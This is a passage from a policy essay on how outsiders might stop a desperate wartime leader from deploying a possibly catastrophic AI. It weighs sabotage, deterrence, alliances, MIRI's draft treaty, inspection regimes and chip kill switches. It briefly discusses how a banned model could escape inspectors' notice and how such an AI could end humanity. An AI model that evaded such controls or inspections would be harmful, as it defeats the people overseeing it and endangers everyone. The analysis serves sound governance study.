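Outsiders might have much less time to stop A's leader. Training an advanced model takes a huge data centre, but copying a finished one onto computers that A already owns might take days. If those computers are in a bunker with no outside connection, covert sabotage may be impossible. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that once sabotage stops working, deterrence depends only on the threat of missiles and becomes dangerously unstable. B is presumably already bombing every useful data centre it can find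 in A, so C's missiles may not add much.

The threat of sabotage also gives a desperate leader no reason to hold back, because successful sabotage only returns the leader to the defeat that was coming anyway. Suppose defeat is worth d = 0.05 to the leader, and the AI has a 10% chance of bringing victory and a 20% chance of causing catastrophe. The gamble is then worth 0.135. If outsiders have a 90% chance of disabling the AI first, the gamble is worth 0.0585, which is still better than giving up. The threat never changes the decision unless outsiders can make failure worse for the leader than defeat, which is difficult when defeat means execution. Carrying out the sabotage would reduce the danger by 90% in this example, but announcing it beforehand might only persuade the leader to hurry.

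Critics at RAND made a similar objection about superpowers, arguing that a state loses about as much by stopping a project as by having a rival destroy it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined state would still have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would reveal its intentions. They doubt that any state would continue whatever the consequences. That may be true of a superpower with a future to protect, but Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that some officials might take the gamble if the choice were to "risk omnicide or lose". Their proposal relies on keeping the most dangerous AI in the hands of rational actors, but a leader with d at 0.05 can be rational and still gamble.

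Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat isn't credible between the United States and China. Neither could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and a country that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could prevent the attack. He also fears a "hair-trigger" standoff in which each side watches the other for a moment of danger that nobody can define. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence creates these dangers, and that agreed warnings and inspections would reduce them. A smaller state like A has fewer sites to hit, but its leader has even more reason to act before an attack.

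Mazarr would rather have states promise not to attack each other's AI and make themselves harder to hurt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience to discourage attacks. C can protect its power grid and laboratories without anyone's permission, which should limit lesser disasters even if it can't stop an AI capable of ending humanity. Mazarr also recommends dispersing and hardening AI facilities, but Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening them in ways rivals would see as a serious escalation. If A had followed Mazarr's advice in peacetime, its AI would be much harder for anyone to stop in war.

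### Two agreements that don't yet exist

Karl Mueller, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), sorts ways of preventing attacks on AI projects into denial, punishment and positive inducements. The same categories are useful for thinking about how to stop the gamble. Threatening punishment hardly works on a leader who already expects the worst, and inducements have to be large when the leader thinks the risk is small. Denial, which here means keeping the AI, or the computers needed to run it, out of the leader's reach, works whatever the leader wants. It takes years to arrange, so outsiders have to start before the war.

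Most countries can't stop such a gamble alone. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that middle powers can neither win a race to superintelligence nor stop one by themselves. They may settle for a "Vassal's Wager", siding with a superpower and hoping it respects their independence after it wins. For this to work, the superpower has to win, keep control of its AI, avoid a ruinous war and then keep its word. Even if each step had a 70% chance once the previous ones had succeeded, all four would happen only about 24% of the time.

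Chatham House, a London think tank, views such alliances more favourably. It describes the United Arab Emirates as a valued American partner rather than a vassal, and thinks alignment can be the most rational choice for a state facing an acute threat. Alignment also benefits outsiders, because a patron can cut off an AI that its client uses through the patron's data centres. A would lose access to the AI if the patron disapproved of the gamble, though a desperate patron might encourage the gamble.

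A related proposal on the forum LessWrong is for middle powers to form a coalition and pressure the superpowers. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence before anyone can make it safe, published a draft treaty that starts with the superpowers instead. The full text is in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

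| | Middle-power coalition | MIRI's draft treaty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who starts it | Middle powers, once members have at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population | The United States and China, which then recruit other states |
| What it restricts | Dangerous AI research, and trade in AI hardware, software and services with non-members | Training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, and research that brings superintelligence closer |
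| How members check | A separate verification system, such as MIRI's | Chip tracking, inspectors in data centres, spying, protection for whistleblowers, and inspections at 24 hours' notice |
| How members enforce it | Export controls, sanctions and finally economic isolation, with force in extreme cases | Sanctions first, then sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes as a last resort |

The treaty would limit the computing power used in training to about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. These limits are practical to enforce because few companies can make the chips or the machines that produce them. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines.

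Both plans claim a right to use force in self-defence before a superintelligence exists. The draft treaty cites the UN Charter, and states that join it would agree not to treat proportionate strikes as aggression. But a treaty can't bind a state that never joined, and the Charter prevails over any agreement that conflicts with it. The treaty could still gradually change the law if enough states signed it and acted on it.

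### Whether they would bind a losing state

The draft treaty bans deploying any system that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, so it forbids A's gamble if the AI could cause human extinction. But its inspectors mainly look for training, and the treaty deliberately lets members keep using existing models. If A connected an old model to its weapons, the inspectors might see only permitted use, and nobody could be certain whether the model met the treaty's definition of a banned system. Scher and colleagues accept that governments would need more invasive controls than the treaty contains once a model is dangerous simply to run. The models of late 2026 may not be that dangerous, but each year without a treaty makes it more likely that A will already have one that is.

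Experts disagree about how well inspectors could recognise a forbidden project. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI, making a ban easier to verify. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to pry into military and economic secrets. Katzke and Futerman may be right about a giant training run, but A's gamble is closer to the case Vaynman and Volpe describe, because the leader could give command of an army to a model used for office work.

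The draft treaty lets a member leave if extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have endangered the country's "supreme interests". Losing an ordinary war probably wouldn't count, though B's use of AI might. The state would have to give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large groups of chips before leaving, so a leader with only a few weeks left would break the treaty instead. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and the sanctions that followed haven't made it disarm. MIRI warns that a state might "dash for the finish line" if it thought it could build superintelligence before others stopped it.

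The middle-power coalition relies even more on penalties, and its designers admit that economic isolation may not stop a superpower that expects total victory. Isolation would have even less effect on a leader who expects to be dead by the end of the month. Both plans would have done more good by keeping A from acquiring many chips in the first place. A small state under an export ban would slowly lose its ability to run large models as its chips wore out, but A needs its chips to last only until the war ends.

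Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each shut down the other's large data centres, or make new chips stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Forethought, a research organisation with a different plan for middle powers, suggests that these countries demand kill switches on American data centres in return for supplying chips, so that the United States can't cut them off from advanced AI once it no longer needs them. Such a switch could stop A's leader without frightening, paying or persuading anyone.

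No state that expects a war will want to give its enemy such a switch. If B could turn off A's chips, it might do so on the first day of the war, shutting down hospitals and air defences along with any dangerous AI. The switch might be useless if A's ally could veto a shutdown. A might accept a lock that several neutral states, including C, could close only by acting together. Engineers would first have to build chips that a government couldn't unlock even in its own bunker, and current methods are at an early stage. Neither agreement is in force, and nor is the Manchester Compact. Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that the political will for their agreement didn't exist.
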